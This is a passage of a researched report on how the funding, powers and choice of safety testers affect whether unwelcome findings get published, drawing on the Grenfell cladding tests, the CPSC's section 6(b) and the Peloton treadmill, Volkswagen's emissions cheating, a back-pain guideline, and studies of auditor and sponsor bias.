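The Building Research Establishment (BRE) was Britain's government laboratory for construction until ministers privatised it in 1997. It kept advising the department responsible for building regulations, but as a contractor. In 1999 a fire spread up the cladding of a block of flats in Irvine, Scotland, and killed a man. A committee of MPs then recommended that the government judge cladding by a new large-scale fire test, and said it should not take a fire with many deaths to make the government act. The department hired BRE to test the cladding systems in common use.

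In the summer of 2001 BRE tested 14 cladding systems, and only four passed. The worst used aluminium composite material (ACM) panels, which have two thin sheets of aluminium around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. Inside Housing's *Government failed to warn of ACM cladding dangers* reports that within three minutes the fire had burned through the outer panels and molten aluminium was dropping from the front. After five minutes the flames were 20 metres high. BRE's staff put the fire out at seven minutes for their own safety.

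The same panels met Class 0, the standard in official guidance for the outer surfaces of tall buildings. Class 0 relied on small-scale tests of how flames spread over a surface and how much a material feeds a fire. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2024) traced how the standard became so misleading. Until 1985, testers had to burn a surface together with whatever was bonded to it. The 1985 guidance dropped that requirement, so readers could assume that a metal-skinned panel qualified whatever its core was made of. Later editions warned that combustible cladding might be dangerous in a tall building even if its surface met the standard, but that warning disappeared in 2006.

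BRE's results reached officials in September 2002, according to Inside Housing's *Catastrophic fire test in 2002 meant government should have had no doubt*. The department did not publish them, warn builders or find out how many buildings had such panels, and it left Class 0 in the guidance. In June 2017 a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower in London spread up panels of the same type and killed 72 people. Officials and landlords later identified this material on 449 buildings.

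The department had paid for the test, and BRE left it to the customer to decide whether to tell anyone, so no manufacturer had to suppress the result. Sarah Colwell, a BRE scientist, told the Inquiry that after the test she had not thought the panels suitable for any high-rise building, and "I don't think anyone did". Asked whether she had warned local authorities or building inspectors, she said she had given the information to the department, which was better placed to issue a warning. She was shocked to learn that it had not issued one.

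The reason officials stayed silent is harder to establish. The Inquiry found that enthusiasm for deregulation led the department to neglect even matters of life and death, but that finding concerns the years after another fatal fire in 2009, so it doesn't explain the silence in 2002. Incompetence may be enough to explain it, since publishing the results would have forced the department to rewrite its guidance, and nobody outside knew there were results to ask for.

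### What the Inquiry found about BRE

The Inquiry blamed both the department and the laboratory. It called the fire the result of "decades of failure" by government and the construction industry, and criticised the department because it "failed even to publish the results" of the 2001 test. It also found that BRE's work on external walls since 1991, when it was still a government laboratory, had suffered from unprofessional conduct, poor reporting and a lack of scientific rigour. For example, BRE's report on a 1991 fire at Knowsley Heights, near Liverpool, did not make clear that the cladding was combustible. Privatisation cannot explain all of BRE's faults, because some of them came before it.

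Selling tests to manufacturers brought other problems. The Inquiry found that some BRE staff had advised manufacturers on how to pass, and that BRE had sometimes put keeping customers ahead of public safety. In 2014 Celotex, which made the insulation later used on most of Grenfell Tower, had BRE test a wall that contained fire-resistant boards in critical places. The wall passed, but BRE's report did not mention the boards. The Inquiry concluded that Celotex had acted dishonestly and that BRE had been complicit.

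Manufacturers' control over their own results also distorted what the public could learn after the fire. In August 2017 the department asked BRE to publish the results of its earlier large-scale tests to help owners choose safer materials. Passive House Plus found that all 30 results published by the time it went to press were passes, probably because the client owned each report and a company whose product had failed had nothing to gain by agreeing to publication. The published results could show building owners which systems were safe, but not which were dangerous or how often systems failed.

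The government apologised in September 2024 and accepted the Inquiry's findings the following February. The Inquiry had recommended that manufacturers disclose a product's full testing history, including failures, and that a new construction regulator take over testing and certification. Ministers accepted a single regulator but refused to let it test and certify products, saying that this would create a new conflict of interest. A regulator that had passed a product might indeed be slow to admit a mistake, but the ministers' decision leaves testing with laboratories that manufacturers choose and pay.

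BRE could have refused these terms in 2001 or asked for a date by which the department had to publish, but either would have risked losing a major customer. If BRE had been a government laboratory, it would have had no such customer to lose, but it would have belonged to the government that was not publishing the findings.

### Section 6(b)

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has much more power than a testing body. It runs a laboratory, but it can also seek fines and go to court to get a dangerous product off the market. Yet section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, which Congress passed in 1972, limits what it can tell the public about a product whose maker people could identify. The usual procedure has four steps:

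1. The commission sends the manufacturer a summary of what it plans to say and invites comments, at least 15 days in advance. Before 2008 the period was 30 days.
2. It takes reasonable steps to make sure that the information is accurate and that disclosing it is fair in the circumstances.
3. If the company objects and the commission decides to go ahead, it gives at least five more days' notice, during which the company can ask a federal court to stop it.
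4. It prints the company's comments with the warning if the company asks.

The commission can shorten the notice period by publishing a finding that public health and safety require it. The rules are stricter for information a company itself reports about a hazard, which the commission can normally disclose only if the company agrees or settles, or if the commission files a formal complaint or makes a similar public finding.

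Section 6(b) gives companies no legal veto over safety warnings. Critics sometimes exaggerate the restriction, as the Los Angeles Times (2021) did when it wrote that the section in effect prevents a warning without the company's permission. But the commission has strong reasons to bargain, because a lawsuit could take longer than a negotiation and it usually wants the company's help with a recall. Robert Adler, then the commission's acting chairman, said in a statement carried by the National Law Review that it must negotiate, "often for weeks", before issuing any kind of safety warning. He called the section a "gag order" that no other federal health and safety agency faces.

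### The Peloton treadmill

Peloton's Tread+ home treadmill could pull children, pets and objects underneath it. When the company reported the hazard to the commission in March 2021, it already had more than 150 reports of such incidents, including 13 injuries and the death of a child, according to Arnold & Porter's *CPSC's Civil Penalty Settlement With Peloton* (2023).

On 17 April the commission publicly warned people with children or pets to stop using the machine. It did so without Peloton's agreement but included the company's comments, as the law required. Members of Congress quoted by The Verge Today blamed section 6(b) for delaying the warning by about a month, during which the commission had to negotiate with Peloton over its wording and timing. Peloton called the warning inaccurate and misleading. On 5 May it agreed to a recall with full refunds, announced jointly with the commission,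 and its chief executive said the company's first response had been a mistake.

The statute left a dangerous machine in people's homes for another month, but Peloton's silence did more harm. The company received its first reports in December 2018 and didn't tell the commission for more than two years. In January 2023 it agreed to pay $19,065,000 to settle charges that it had reported the hazard late and distributed recalled treadmills (CPSC, *Peloton Agrees to Pay $19 Million Civil Penalty*, 2023). Such penalties had been rare. The Los Angeles Times counted two in 2019 and none in 2020, so a company that kept quiet had little reason to expect one.

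### The defence of section 6(b)

The argument for section 6(b) is that a false alarm can ruin a company before anyone corrects it. Sinclair Weeks had said much the same about Jess Ritchie's battery additive. In 1973 the newly founded commission mistakenly put two toys by Marlin Toy Products, a small Wisconsin company, on a list of banned products, although the company had already removed the dangerous parts. Marlin lost much of its Christmas trade. A manufacturer that sees a warning in advance can catch such an error quickly.

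This is a good argument for showing the company a draft, but a weaker one for waiting weeks when the facts are not in dispute, and Peloton did not deny that a child had died. The commission must publicly retract a statement that turns out to be inaccurate or misleading, which may restore at least some of a company's sales, but nothing can undo an injury that an earlier warning would have prevented.

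Congress has made one large exception. Since 2011 the commission has run a public website, SaferProducts.gov, where consumers report injuries and hazards by product name. The manufacturer gets a short period to comment or point out errors, and the commission then normally publishes the report within a fixed time, even if the company objects. The website could serve as a model for the commission's own warnings, though a mistaken government finding would do more damage than a mistaken consumer complaint because the public gives it more weight.

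Unlike the Bureau of Mines, which could have refused its contract, the commission was bound by section 6(b) because only Congress can change a statute. Five days after the Peloton warning, three members of Congress introduced a bill to repeal the section. The Consumer Federation of America's *Anti-Secrecy Legislation Would Untie Hands of Nation's Product Safety Regulators* (2021) supported the bill, but Congress did not pass it, and section 6(b) was still in force in 2025.

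## Do legal powers and budgets decide whether an unwelcome finding survives?

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission can take a company to court, but usually the product is already on sale by then. Some agencies have a stronger power, because a company cannot sell its product without their approval. The threat of losing that approval made Volkswagen admit in 2015 that its diesel cars cheated on emissions tests, after more than a year of explaining the measurements away. Germany's vehicle authority could also refuse approval, but it did not uncover the cheating. An American health agency with no power to approve products lost a fifth of its budget after offending back surgeons, and stopped writing medical guidelines.

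### How the cars detected a test

Diesel exhaust contains nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Removing them costs the carmaker or the driver money. One kind of equipment burns extra fuel to clean itself, and another uses a urea solution that the owner has to refill.

Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, where a driver followed a published pattern of speeds with the car's wheels on rollers called a dynamometer. Volkswagen programmed the engine's computer to detect that pattern. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the software checked the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure. On the rollers, a car can reach 90 kilometres an hour without anyone turning the steering wheel, which rarely happens on a road. The computer ran the emission controls fully when the readings matched a test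 and cut them back otherwise. American and European law both ban such "defeat devices", with narrow exceptions.

DieselNet, a technical reference site, summarises American prosecutors' allegations about the software's later history. Engineers called the clean setting "dyno mode" and the other "street mode". In 2012, exhaust parts were failing in customers' cars, and the engineers suspected that too much time in dyno mode was wearing them out. They explained the software to two managers, who encouraged them to keep hiding it. In 2014 they changed it so that a car started in street mode and switched to dyno mode only when it detected a test. They also added the check on the steering wheel's angle.

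### The road tests of 2014

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, paid West Virginia University less than $100,000 to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. The ICCT expected the cars to do well, because the American NOx limit was much stricter than Europe's. The researchers put a portable analyser in the back of each of three cars, drove them through cities, on motorways and up hills, and published the results in May 2014. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had passed a laboratory test on rollers at the California Air Resources Board (CARB).

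The third car, a BMW, stayed at or below the limit on most routes. This made a fault in the portable equipment unlikely and showed that a diesel could meet the limit outside the laboratory. But the results did not prove cheating, because a broken part or unusually hard driving can also raise emissions. Volkswagen offered explanations of this kind for more than a year.

### How the regulators obtained an admission

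In December 2014 Volkswagen began recalling about 500,000 American cars for a software update that it said would solve the problem. CARB tested updated cars the following spring and found they still emitted far too much on the road. It shared its results with the EPA and the company in July 2015. The two agencies then said they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the difference.

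Every car sold in the United States must have an EPA certificate, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, and California also requires its own approval. The U.S. Code lets the head of the EPA have new models tested "in such manner as he deems appropriate", so the agency did not have to accept a pass on the usual test.

In August a Volkswagen employee disobeyed instructions and told CARB that the cars treated their exhaust differently on the rollers and on the road. According to CARB (2015), the company formally admitted this on 3 September. The agencies announced the violations on 18 September and said that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. Under the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by false statements. The department announced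 in March 2017 that the company had agreed to a $2.8 billion penalty.

The order of events is good evidence that the power to refuse approval mattered. Volkswagen resisted the university's measurements for 14 months, then conceded about two months after CARB shared its own. The evidence is imperfect because CARB's tests had also ruled out most of the company's excuses. But if Volkswagen hadn't needed certificates, it could have stopped answering CARB's questions.

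The same power had not helped reveal the cheating. The EPA had certified these diesels every year since the 2009 models because they passed a test that their software could recognise. The agency did not add screening for defeat devices to its regular checks until September 2015, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. CARB soon used its new tests to find evidence of another device in Volkswagen's larger 3.0-litre diesels.

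### The Joint Research Centre's measurements

European officials had much the same evidence earlier. Weiss, Bonnel and colleagues tested 12 vehicles on four routes for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, and reported the results in *Analyzing on-road emissions of light-duty vehicles with portable emission measurement systems (PEMS)* (2011). Over a whole route, the diesels typically emitted two to four times their NOx limit. A second report, in 2013, warned that a modern car could detect a laboratory test, making a defeat device possible.

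Nobody seems to have attacked the Joint Research Centre or its budget over these findings, probably because the reports did not name the carmakers. The Commission disclosed the brands later, in the centre's *JRC 2011 and 2013 studies on methodologies to measure light-duty vehicle emissions*, and explained that the studies had compared ways of measuring emissions. That was a fair description, but it also meant that nobody had asked the centre whether a particular company was breaking the law.

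Other European testers also avoided naming the cars they tested. In October 2014 the ICCT (2014) reported that the worst of the new diesels it had examined emitted 25 times the limit on the road, but it identified the cars only by letter. TNO (2016), the Dutch research organisation, wrote that until then it had always withheld makes and models. The US Bureau of Standards had also avoided conflict with manufacturers by withholding product names.

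West Virginia University's report did not name the manufacturers either. But in this case the California Air Resources Board, which could refuse approval, knew who had made the cars because it had tested them in its laboratory.

The European findings led to change, but slowly. In 2011 the Commission set up a group to design an on-road test, which became compulsory for new models in September 2017. At first the test allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit. It did not apply to diesels already sold, and the Commission could not withdraw their approvals because that power belonged to national authorities.

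### Germany's vehicle authority

Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), could have refused or withdrawn approval for many of these cars. Its approvals are valid throughout the European Union. But it relied on tests by private technical firms that the manufacturers hired, and it did not routinely ask what the engine software did. After the scandal, the transport ministry (BMVI) told the KBA to make manufacturers declare any device that reduced emission controls to protect the engine and disclose how it worked in the software. In doubtful cases, the KBA would measure emissions on the road.

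In October 2016 the KBA's representative told a European Parliament inquiry that he had never heard the term "defeat device" before September 2015. Greens/EFA's *German type approval authority “Kraftfahrtbundesamt” leaves many questions open* (2016) calls this very hard to believe. The Greens are political opponents of the diesel industry, but their doubt was reasonable because European law had banned defeat devices for years and the KBA was responsible for enforcing the ban. If the representative was telling the truth, ignorance was at least as much of a problem at the authority as favouritism.

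The evidence of favouritism is stronger for the period after the scandal. The newspaper Bild reported that the KBA had described software in a Porsche Macan as a "defeat device", then changed this to a "modification of the emissions performance" in the published version after the company intervened. Clean Energy Wire's *Federal Motor Transport Authority sugarcoated investigation reports* (2017) relays the story and the transport ministry's reply that such technical exchanges with manufacturers were standard and necessary.

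The reply is partly reasonable, because a manufacturer can correct a tester's mistakes about how an engine works. But the reported change was to the legal term for what the KBA had found, and no measurement explains it. European law also allows some defeat devices, for instance to prevent engine damage, so Porsche could have defended its software without having the term removed.

The ministry held back the results of its own diesel tests for more than two months, and similarly explained that it was checking with the carmakers whether the results were plausible. The KBA and a ministry committee met industry representatives 46 times, according to the Süddeutsche Zeitung report summarised in Clean Energy Wire's *This is how thoughtful the transport minister treats companies* (2018). The number of meetings alone proves little, because the investigation covered many models. A count of how often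 the results changed after a meeting would be more useful.

German officials also read the law more leniently than the Americans did. According to a document in the files of the Bundestag, the German parliament, the device in the 3.0-litre diesels was an offence only under American law, not in Europe. The KBA's first checks supported this view, according to the same document, but were not finished. The authorities later ordered recalls of some Audi and Porsche models with such engines. In 2023 a German court ruled that the KBA had unlawfully approved a Volkswagen software update that still reduced emission controls in cool weather.

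The KBA used its powers after Volkswagen had admitted the cheating to American regulators. In October 2015 it rejected the company's plan for a voluntary recall and ordered it to recall 2.4 million cars. Die Linke (2018), then an opposition party, argued that the authorities should also have fined Volkswagen. German state prosecutors did fine the company €1 billion in June 2018. By the time the KBA acted, however, the cheating was public and doing nothing had become harder than acting.

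### The back-pain guideline

The US Congress created the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) in 1989 to find out which medical treatments worked. The agency funded research and organised panels to write guidelines for doctors. It could not license doctors or approve devices, and doctors did not have to follow its guidelines.

In December 1994 the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) released *Acute Lower Back Problems in Adults*, a guideline on roughly the first three months of pain. The panel had reviewed nearly 4,000 studies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Experts Push Low-Tech Care for Back Pain*. It concluded that most patients recover within about a month. It recommended simple painkillers and staying active for most patients, and surgery for only a minority. It found no good evidence for spinal fusion in acute cases unless the spine was fractured or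 dislocated. Spinal fusion joins two or more vertebrae with grafted bone, often held in place by metal screws.

Fusion was the fastest-growing back operation at the time, and the screws added $13,000 to each one, according to figures Richard Deyo gives in *Hope or Hype*. Deyo, a doctor, sat on the guideline panel and led a related research team that AHCPR funded. The team's review of fusion had already angered surgeons because it found little evidence for the operation and frequent complications.

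The New Republic's *The North American Spine Society Has A Track Record* reprints an account of what happened next. The society, a surgeons' association, set up a committee that attacked the team's methods and accused the agency of wasting taxpayers' money. Neil Kahanovitz, a back surgeon, founded the Center for Patient Advocacy to lobby Congress. One of his patients worked for Representative Henry Bonilla, who became a leader of the House effort to end AHCPR's funding. Sofamor Danek, which made the screws, tried to get a court order to stop the guideline.

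The back surgeons were also lucky that Republicans had just won Congress, and probably could not have done so much damage otherwise. The Republicans were looking for programmes to cut, and they detested President Bill Clinton's failed health reform, for which AHCPR had supplied data. The House Budget Committee recommended ending the agency's funding and accused it of having "performed an advocacy role". Two years earlier, under a Democratic Congress, eye surgeons had attacked the agency's research on cataracts, but that dispute never extended to its budget.

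### The budget cut and the work the agency gave up

An amendment to remove all the agency's money failed, but the House voted to cut its budget to $65 million. AHCPR fared better in the Senate, where some Republicans defended it. One of them was Frist, who had just taken his seat and later recalled that the health economist Uwe Reinhardt had asked him to help. The final budget was $125 million, down 21 percent from $159 million.

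Other accounts give larger figures for the cut. Dynamic Chiropractic's *AHCPR Undergoes Reconstructive Surgery* and Managed Care (1999) both report that Congress halved the budget, which is closer to the House's vote than to the final cut. Deyo puts the cut at 25 percent, which matches the reduction the agency made to its existing grants and contracts. He adds that the agency could start no new projects for years.

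In 1996 AHCPR stopped writing guidelines. It went on reviewing evidence but left the recommendations to medical societies and other groups. In 1999 Congress renewed the agency with overwhelming support, as *AHCPR And The Changing Politics Of Health Services Research* (2003) describes, and renamed it the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, dropping the word "policy". In 2009 Congress gave it $300 million to compare treatments. The agency had regained more money than it lost, but it did not go back to writing its own guidelines.

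The agency's later behaviour suggests that it learned the lesson. Lin (2013), a family doctor, writes that the renamed agency distanced itself from unpopular advice on breast-cancer screening and repeatedly delayed advice against routine prostate-cancer tests. This caution made the agency somewhat less useful and gave it little protection, since a House subcommittee still tried to abolish it in 2012.

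The guideline survived in that the agency did not withdraw it and anyone could read it. By contrast, in the Bureau of Standards' settlement after 1953, the director kept his job but the battery circular remained unavailable to the public.

### Were the surgeons right?

One complaint was that the panel was biased. By Deyo's count, only four of its 23 members were surgeons, but its chairman, Stanley Bigos, was an orthopaedic surgeon. The research team's *Meta-analysis of the results of lumbar spine fusion* (Turner, Herron and Deyo, 1993) also had an author from the surgeons' side, Larry Herron of the Central Coast Spine Institute. Most back pain never reaches a surgeon, so a panel made up mainly of surgeons would also have been a strange choice.

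The complaint about the evidence was more serious. An early review had found that on average 68 percent of fusion patients had a satisfactory result, but the figure ranged from 16 to 95 percent between studies and was lower in studies that followed patients from the start. Few studies had a comparison group. Back pain often improves by itself, so a surgeon who operated on everyone could not tell whether the surgery had helped, just as a garage that put AD-X2 into every battery could not tell whether the additive worked. The reviewers rightly asked for randomised trials.

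Those trials partly supported the surgeons. *The role of surgery for treatment of low back pain* (2016) reviews large American trials that support surgery for slipped discs, narrowed spinal canals and slipped vertebrae, although many patients switched treatments, which made the treatments harder to compare. Much of that surgery was not fusion. For long-lasting pain from worn discs, a Swedish trial in 2001 found fusion better than ordinary physiotherapy, but later Norwegian and British trials found little or no advantage over an intensive exercise programme.

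None of this overturns the guideline, which did not cover chronic pain. The American trials mostly enrolled people whose symptoms had lasted weeks or months, and the guideline allowed surgery for severe leg pain that persisted. The surgeons could still reasonably worry that insurers would apply advice on acute pain to chronic cases. Their society had said openly that insurers or regulators might use the research to limit fusions.

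ISASS, a society of spine surgeons, has raised a related objection to the agency's more recent reviews. In its comments, *Agency for Healthcare Quality and Research (AHRQ)*, it questions using non-surgical treatment as the comparison for patients it has already failed to help. This is a fair warning against comparing surgery with more of the same treatment, but it does not rule out comparing surgery with a better exercise programme, as the Norwegian and British trials did.

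The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, and two other advisory bodies had no operations to protect, but they had also questioned whether the guideline programme was effective. Their doubts could justify improving or closing the programme, but not abolishing the research intended to settle the question.

### How much does legal power explain?

Deyo records that Kahanovitz's group of back surgeons wanted to eliminate AHCPR but only to curtail the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates the screws. A manufacturer needs the FDA's permission to sell a new device, so closing the FDA would leave nobody to grant permission unless Congress also rewrote the law. Surgeons would lose nothing if AHCPR closed, and developers would lose nothing if today's AI testing institutes closed, since the institutes approve nothing. The power to approve therefore probably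 protects an agency from closure as well as giving its findings force. But the FDA is also far larger and better known than AHCPR, so the comparison can't show how much of its safety comes from that power.

Yet the KBA had this protection and did little with it before 2015. The obvious rival explanation is the strength of the home industry. Carmakers directly employed 800,000 people in Germany, according to DW, and a government spokeswoman called carmaking "a strategically important industry". In the United States, Volkswagen was a foreign company and few people drove diesel cars, so refusing to certify them did very little harm to the American economy.

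But American regulators have been tough on domestic companies too. In 1995 General Motors agreed to pay $45 million to settle a case over defeat devices in Cadillacs, and in 1998 makers of truck engines, including Caterpillar and Cummins, reached a settlement worth about $1 billion. The EPA's *Notice of Violation* to Fiat Chrysler, in January 2017, listed eight undisclosed devices in diesels that included American-built pickup trucks. The size of the home industry therefore explains the KBA's reluctance better than it explains the EPA's firmness.

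The other rival explanation is that the Americans had a second tester. Without the university's measurements, the EPA might have gone on certifying Volkswagen's diesels. But at least three groups in Europe measured the same problem, and their results led to no action against any company. A second tester seems to help most when it can take its results to an agency that is able and willing to refuse approval.

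The number of approvals a company needs may also matter. Volkswagen had to satisfy both the EPA and CARB to sell its cars across the United States, so either could stop it in California, the largest market. In Europe, one national authority's approval was enough for every country, and a manufacturer could choose which authority to ask. In 2016, German officials complained that some Fiat diesels reduced their emission controls after about 22 minutes, while the official test lasted just under 20. Italy, which had approved the cars, replied that they were legal, and the KBA could not withdraw another country's approval.

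The European Union has since changed the rules. The Joint Research Centre now tests cars already on the market, as Clairotte (2018) describes in *Joint Research Centre 2017 light-duty vehicles emissions testing*. Since September 2020 the Commission has also been able to order recalls itself and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each non-compliant car.

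## Is there measured evidence that who pays and selects a tester changes the results?

The evidence is good for private testers chosen by the company they test. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors hired by factories falsely reported 29 percent of pollution readings as legal. Changing how the auditors were chosen, paid and checked cut false reports by about 80 percent. The evidence on government testers is much weaker, and nobody seems to have run a comparable study on AI evaluators. Case histories cannot show how often pressure changes a result, because people remember disputes like AD-X2 for their drama.

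### How Gujarat's factories hired their auditors

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in a later experiment chose and paid a private firm to do the audit. The firm visited three times a year, sampled the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

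As safeguards, the court had barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to disqualify auditors that filed false reports. But the audit prices in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) suggest that the safeguards were not working. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the samples. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely read them.

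### The experiment

The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They chose 233 at random for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system ran for the audit years 2009 and 2010 and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever it reported.
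- Engineering colleges measured a random fifth of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took new measurements at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors beforehand. This let the researchers compare what each group of auditors reported with what an independent team found.

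### One reading near the limit

The legal limit for soot and dust from a boiler chimney was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Suppose a boiler emits 190. If the auditor reports that figure, the client could be penalised and the auditor may lose next year's contract. Reporting 140 would keep the client happy, and nobody could tell from the report that the figure was false, because some boilers do emit 140. Reporting 40 would be riskier because such a low figure might attract an inspector's attention.

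The false readings become visible only when someone puts many reports together. These are the shares of plants under the old system at each level of soot and dust:

| Reading (mg per cubic metre) | Auditors' reports | Independent measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Below 112.5 | 20% | 22% |
| 112.5 to 150, just within the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Above 150 | 7% | 59% |

The two columns show almost the same number of plants comfortably within the limit. They differ on the rest, most of which the auditors placed just below 150. If 59 of every 100 plants broke the limit and the auditors reported only 7, at least 52 received a false pass.

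If the readings just below the limit came from plants spending exactly enough on filters to comply, the independent measurements would have clustered there too. Random day-to-day variation in emissions would not concentrate readings in that range. A stronger alternative explanation is that auditors arranged their visits in advance and the colleges did not, so a plant could have run its equipment properly only for the auditor, much as Volkswagen's cars did for a laboratory test. That may explain part of the gap. But plants under the new system also knew when the auditor was coming, and their auditors' reports were much closer to the independent measurements.

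### What the new system changed

Across all pollutants, the colleges found 56 percent of readings at the old-system plants within the limits, while the auditors reported about 84 percent. The new system reduced this gap from 29 percentage points to about 5, but it did not end false reporting. Auditors still reported 39 percent of soot readings just below the limit, while the colleges found 14 percent in that range.

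Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant it had been assigned than at a plant that had hired it. The new system therefore changed how individual firms reported, rather than merely attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (standard error 0.10). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the researchers' own network, gives the reduction as 28 percent. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. This fits the regulator's practice of using its harshest penalties, such as cutting off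 a plant's electricity, mainly against plants far above the limit.

The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on honesty. Part of the pollution effect comes from a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues kept those readings because the plants had records of violations and their other samples were also very high.

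A larger limitation is that the four changes were tested as a package, so the results don't show how much of the effect came from changing who pays and selects the auditor and how much came from checking the auditor's work. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another, because random checks do little if a plant can still reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract, and assigning auditors won't help much if the fee is too low to cover the sampling.

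The regulator adopted random assignment in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so that neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice.

### New York's inspection garages

Car inspections in New York State come closer to isolating the effect of letting customers choose their tester, because the state fixes the price. Drivers can take their cars to any licensed private garage for an emissions test, and garage owners hope to keep their repair business. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

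Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for each car's make, model, age and mileage. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so each extra rival led garages to pass roughly one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed.

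More garages in an area could also mean better mechanics, but two comparisons count against this explanation:

- Some garages test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby.
- A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's computer shortly before the test, which leaves some of its self-checks incomplete. The rules allowed two incomplete checks on cars from 2000 or earlier and only one on newer cars, so the trick was easier with older cars. Rivals raised the pass rate for older cars and had almost no effect on newer ones.

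Nobody measured these cars a second time, so Bennett and colleagues had to infer cheating from the pattern of results, whereas the Gujarat researchers could observe it. The effect of one more rival is also small compared with the total amount of cheating. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies from California, Mexico and New York, which estimated that 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should have failed were fraudulently passed. Garages with no rival within 0.2 miles were probably lenient too, since drivers could go a little further to another garage.

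### Drug trials and their sponsors

The largest body of evidence comes from medicine, where companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review from the international medical evidence network Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies with others. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, although the reviewers rated the evidence for this as low quality.

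The sponsored studies did as well as the others on the usual checks for bias, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. But their conclusions agreed less often with their own results, so a reader who checked only the method could miss the bias. AD-X2's supporters had likewise drawn a stronger conclusion from the MIT tests than the data allowed.

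The comparison has a weakness, because companies may sponsor trials of better drugs or choose weaker rivals to compare them with. The economist Tamar Oostrom addressed this by comparing trials of the same two drugs funded by different companies. Health Tech World's *Bias found when drug manufacturers fund clinical trials* reports that a drug still did much better in trials funded by its own manufacturer. Variations in dose, trial length and patients explained little of the difference, but publication bias, the tendency for disappointing trials to stay unpublished, contributed to it.

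A later review, *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects*, found no statistically significant link between company funding and the size of a treatment's measured benefit. But in trials with a high risk that the funder had influenced the work, benefits were exaggerated by 12 percent on average (uncertainty range 3 to 21 percent). The reviewers wanted this result confirmed. If it holds, the terms attached to funding matter more than the funding itself, and a contract like the one that let the Ethyl corporation approve the Bureau of Mines' manuscripts is worse than a grant without conditions.

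Industry sponsorship does not always push results in the same direction. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal studies of cholesterol-lowering statins showed larger benefits when industry had not paid for them. Only three of the studies had purely industry funding, so the evidence is weak. The gap may still reflect a real difference in incentives, because a company that overrates a drug in animals can waste a great deal of money testing it in people.

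### Surveys of government scientists

Government scientists don't depend on one company's fees, and researchers have mostly studied the pressure on them through surveys. The Union of Concerned Scientists and Iowa State University ran a survey that drew nearly 5,000 responses from 16 federal agencies, according to the union's *New Survey Offers First Look into Science in the Trump Era* (2018). On average across the agencies, 50 percent of respondents agreed that political interests hindered science-based decisions, according to SEJ's *Federal Agencies*. The union is an advocacy group that campaigns against such interference.

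The Union of Concerned Scientists' next report, *Getting Science Back on Track* (2023), covered six agencies and found improvements under President Biden. PEER, which supports public employees who report wrongdoing, pointed out that only 1,828 of the 46,616 scientists contacted, or 3.9 percent, had answered the survey. Angry scientists may have been more likely to reply and frightened ones less likely, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

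In 2025 The Wildlife Society and 13 other organisations surveyed their members about the effects of that year's federal policy changes on scientists. The survey went to members regardless of employer, so it is a poor guide to conditions inside government laboratories. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Attacks on Science Tracker Methodology* (2026) instead describes a count of separate instances of political interference. But such a count misses interference that never becomes known, including quiet pressure, which is the kind most likely to succeed.

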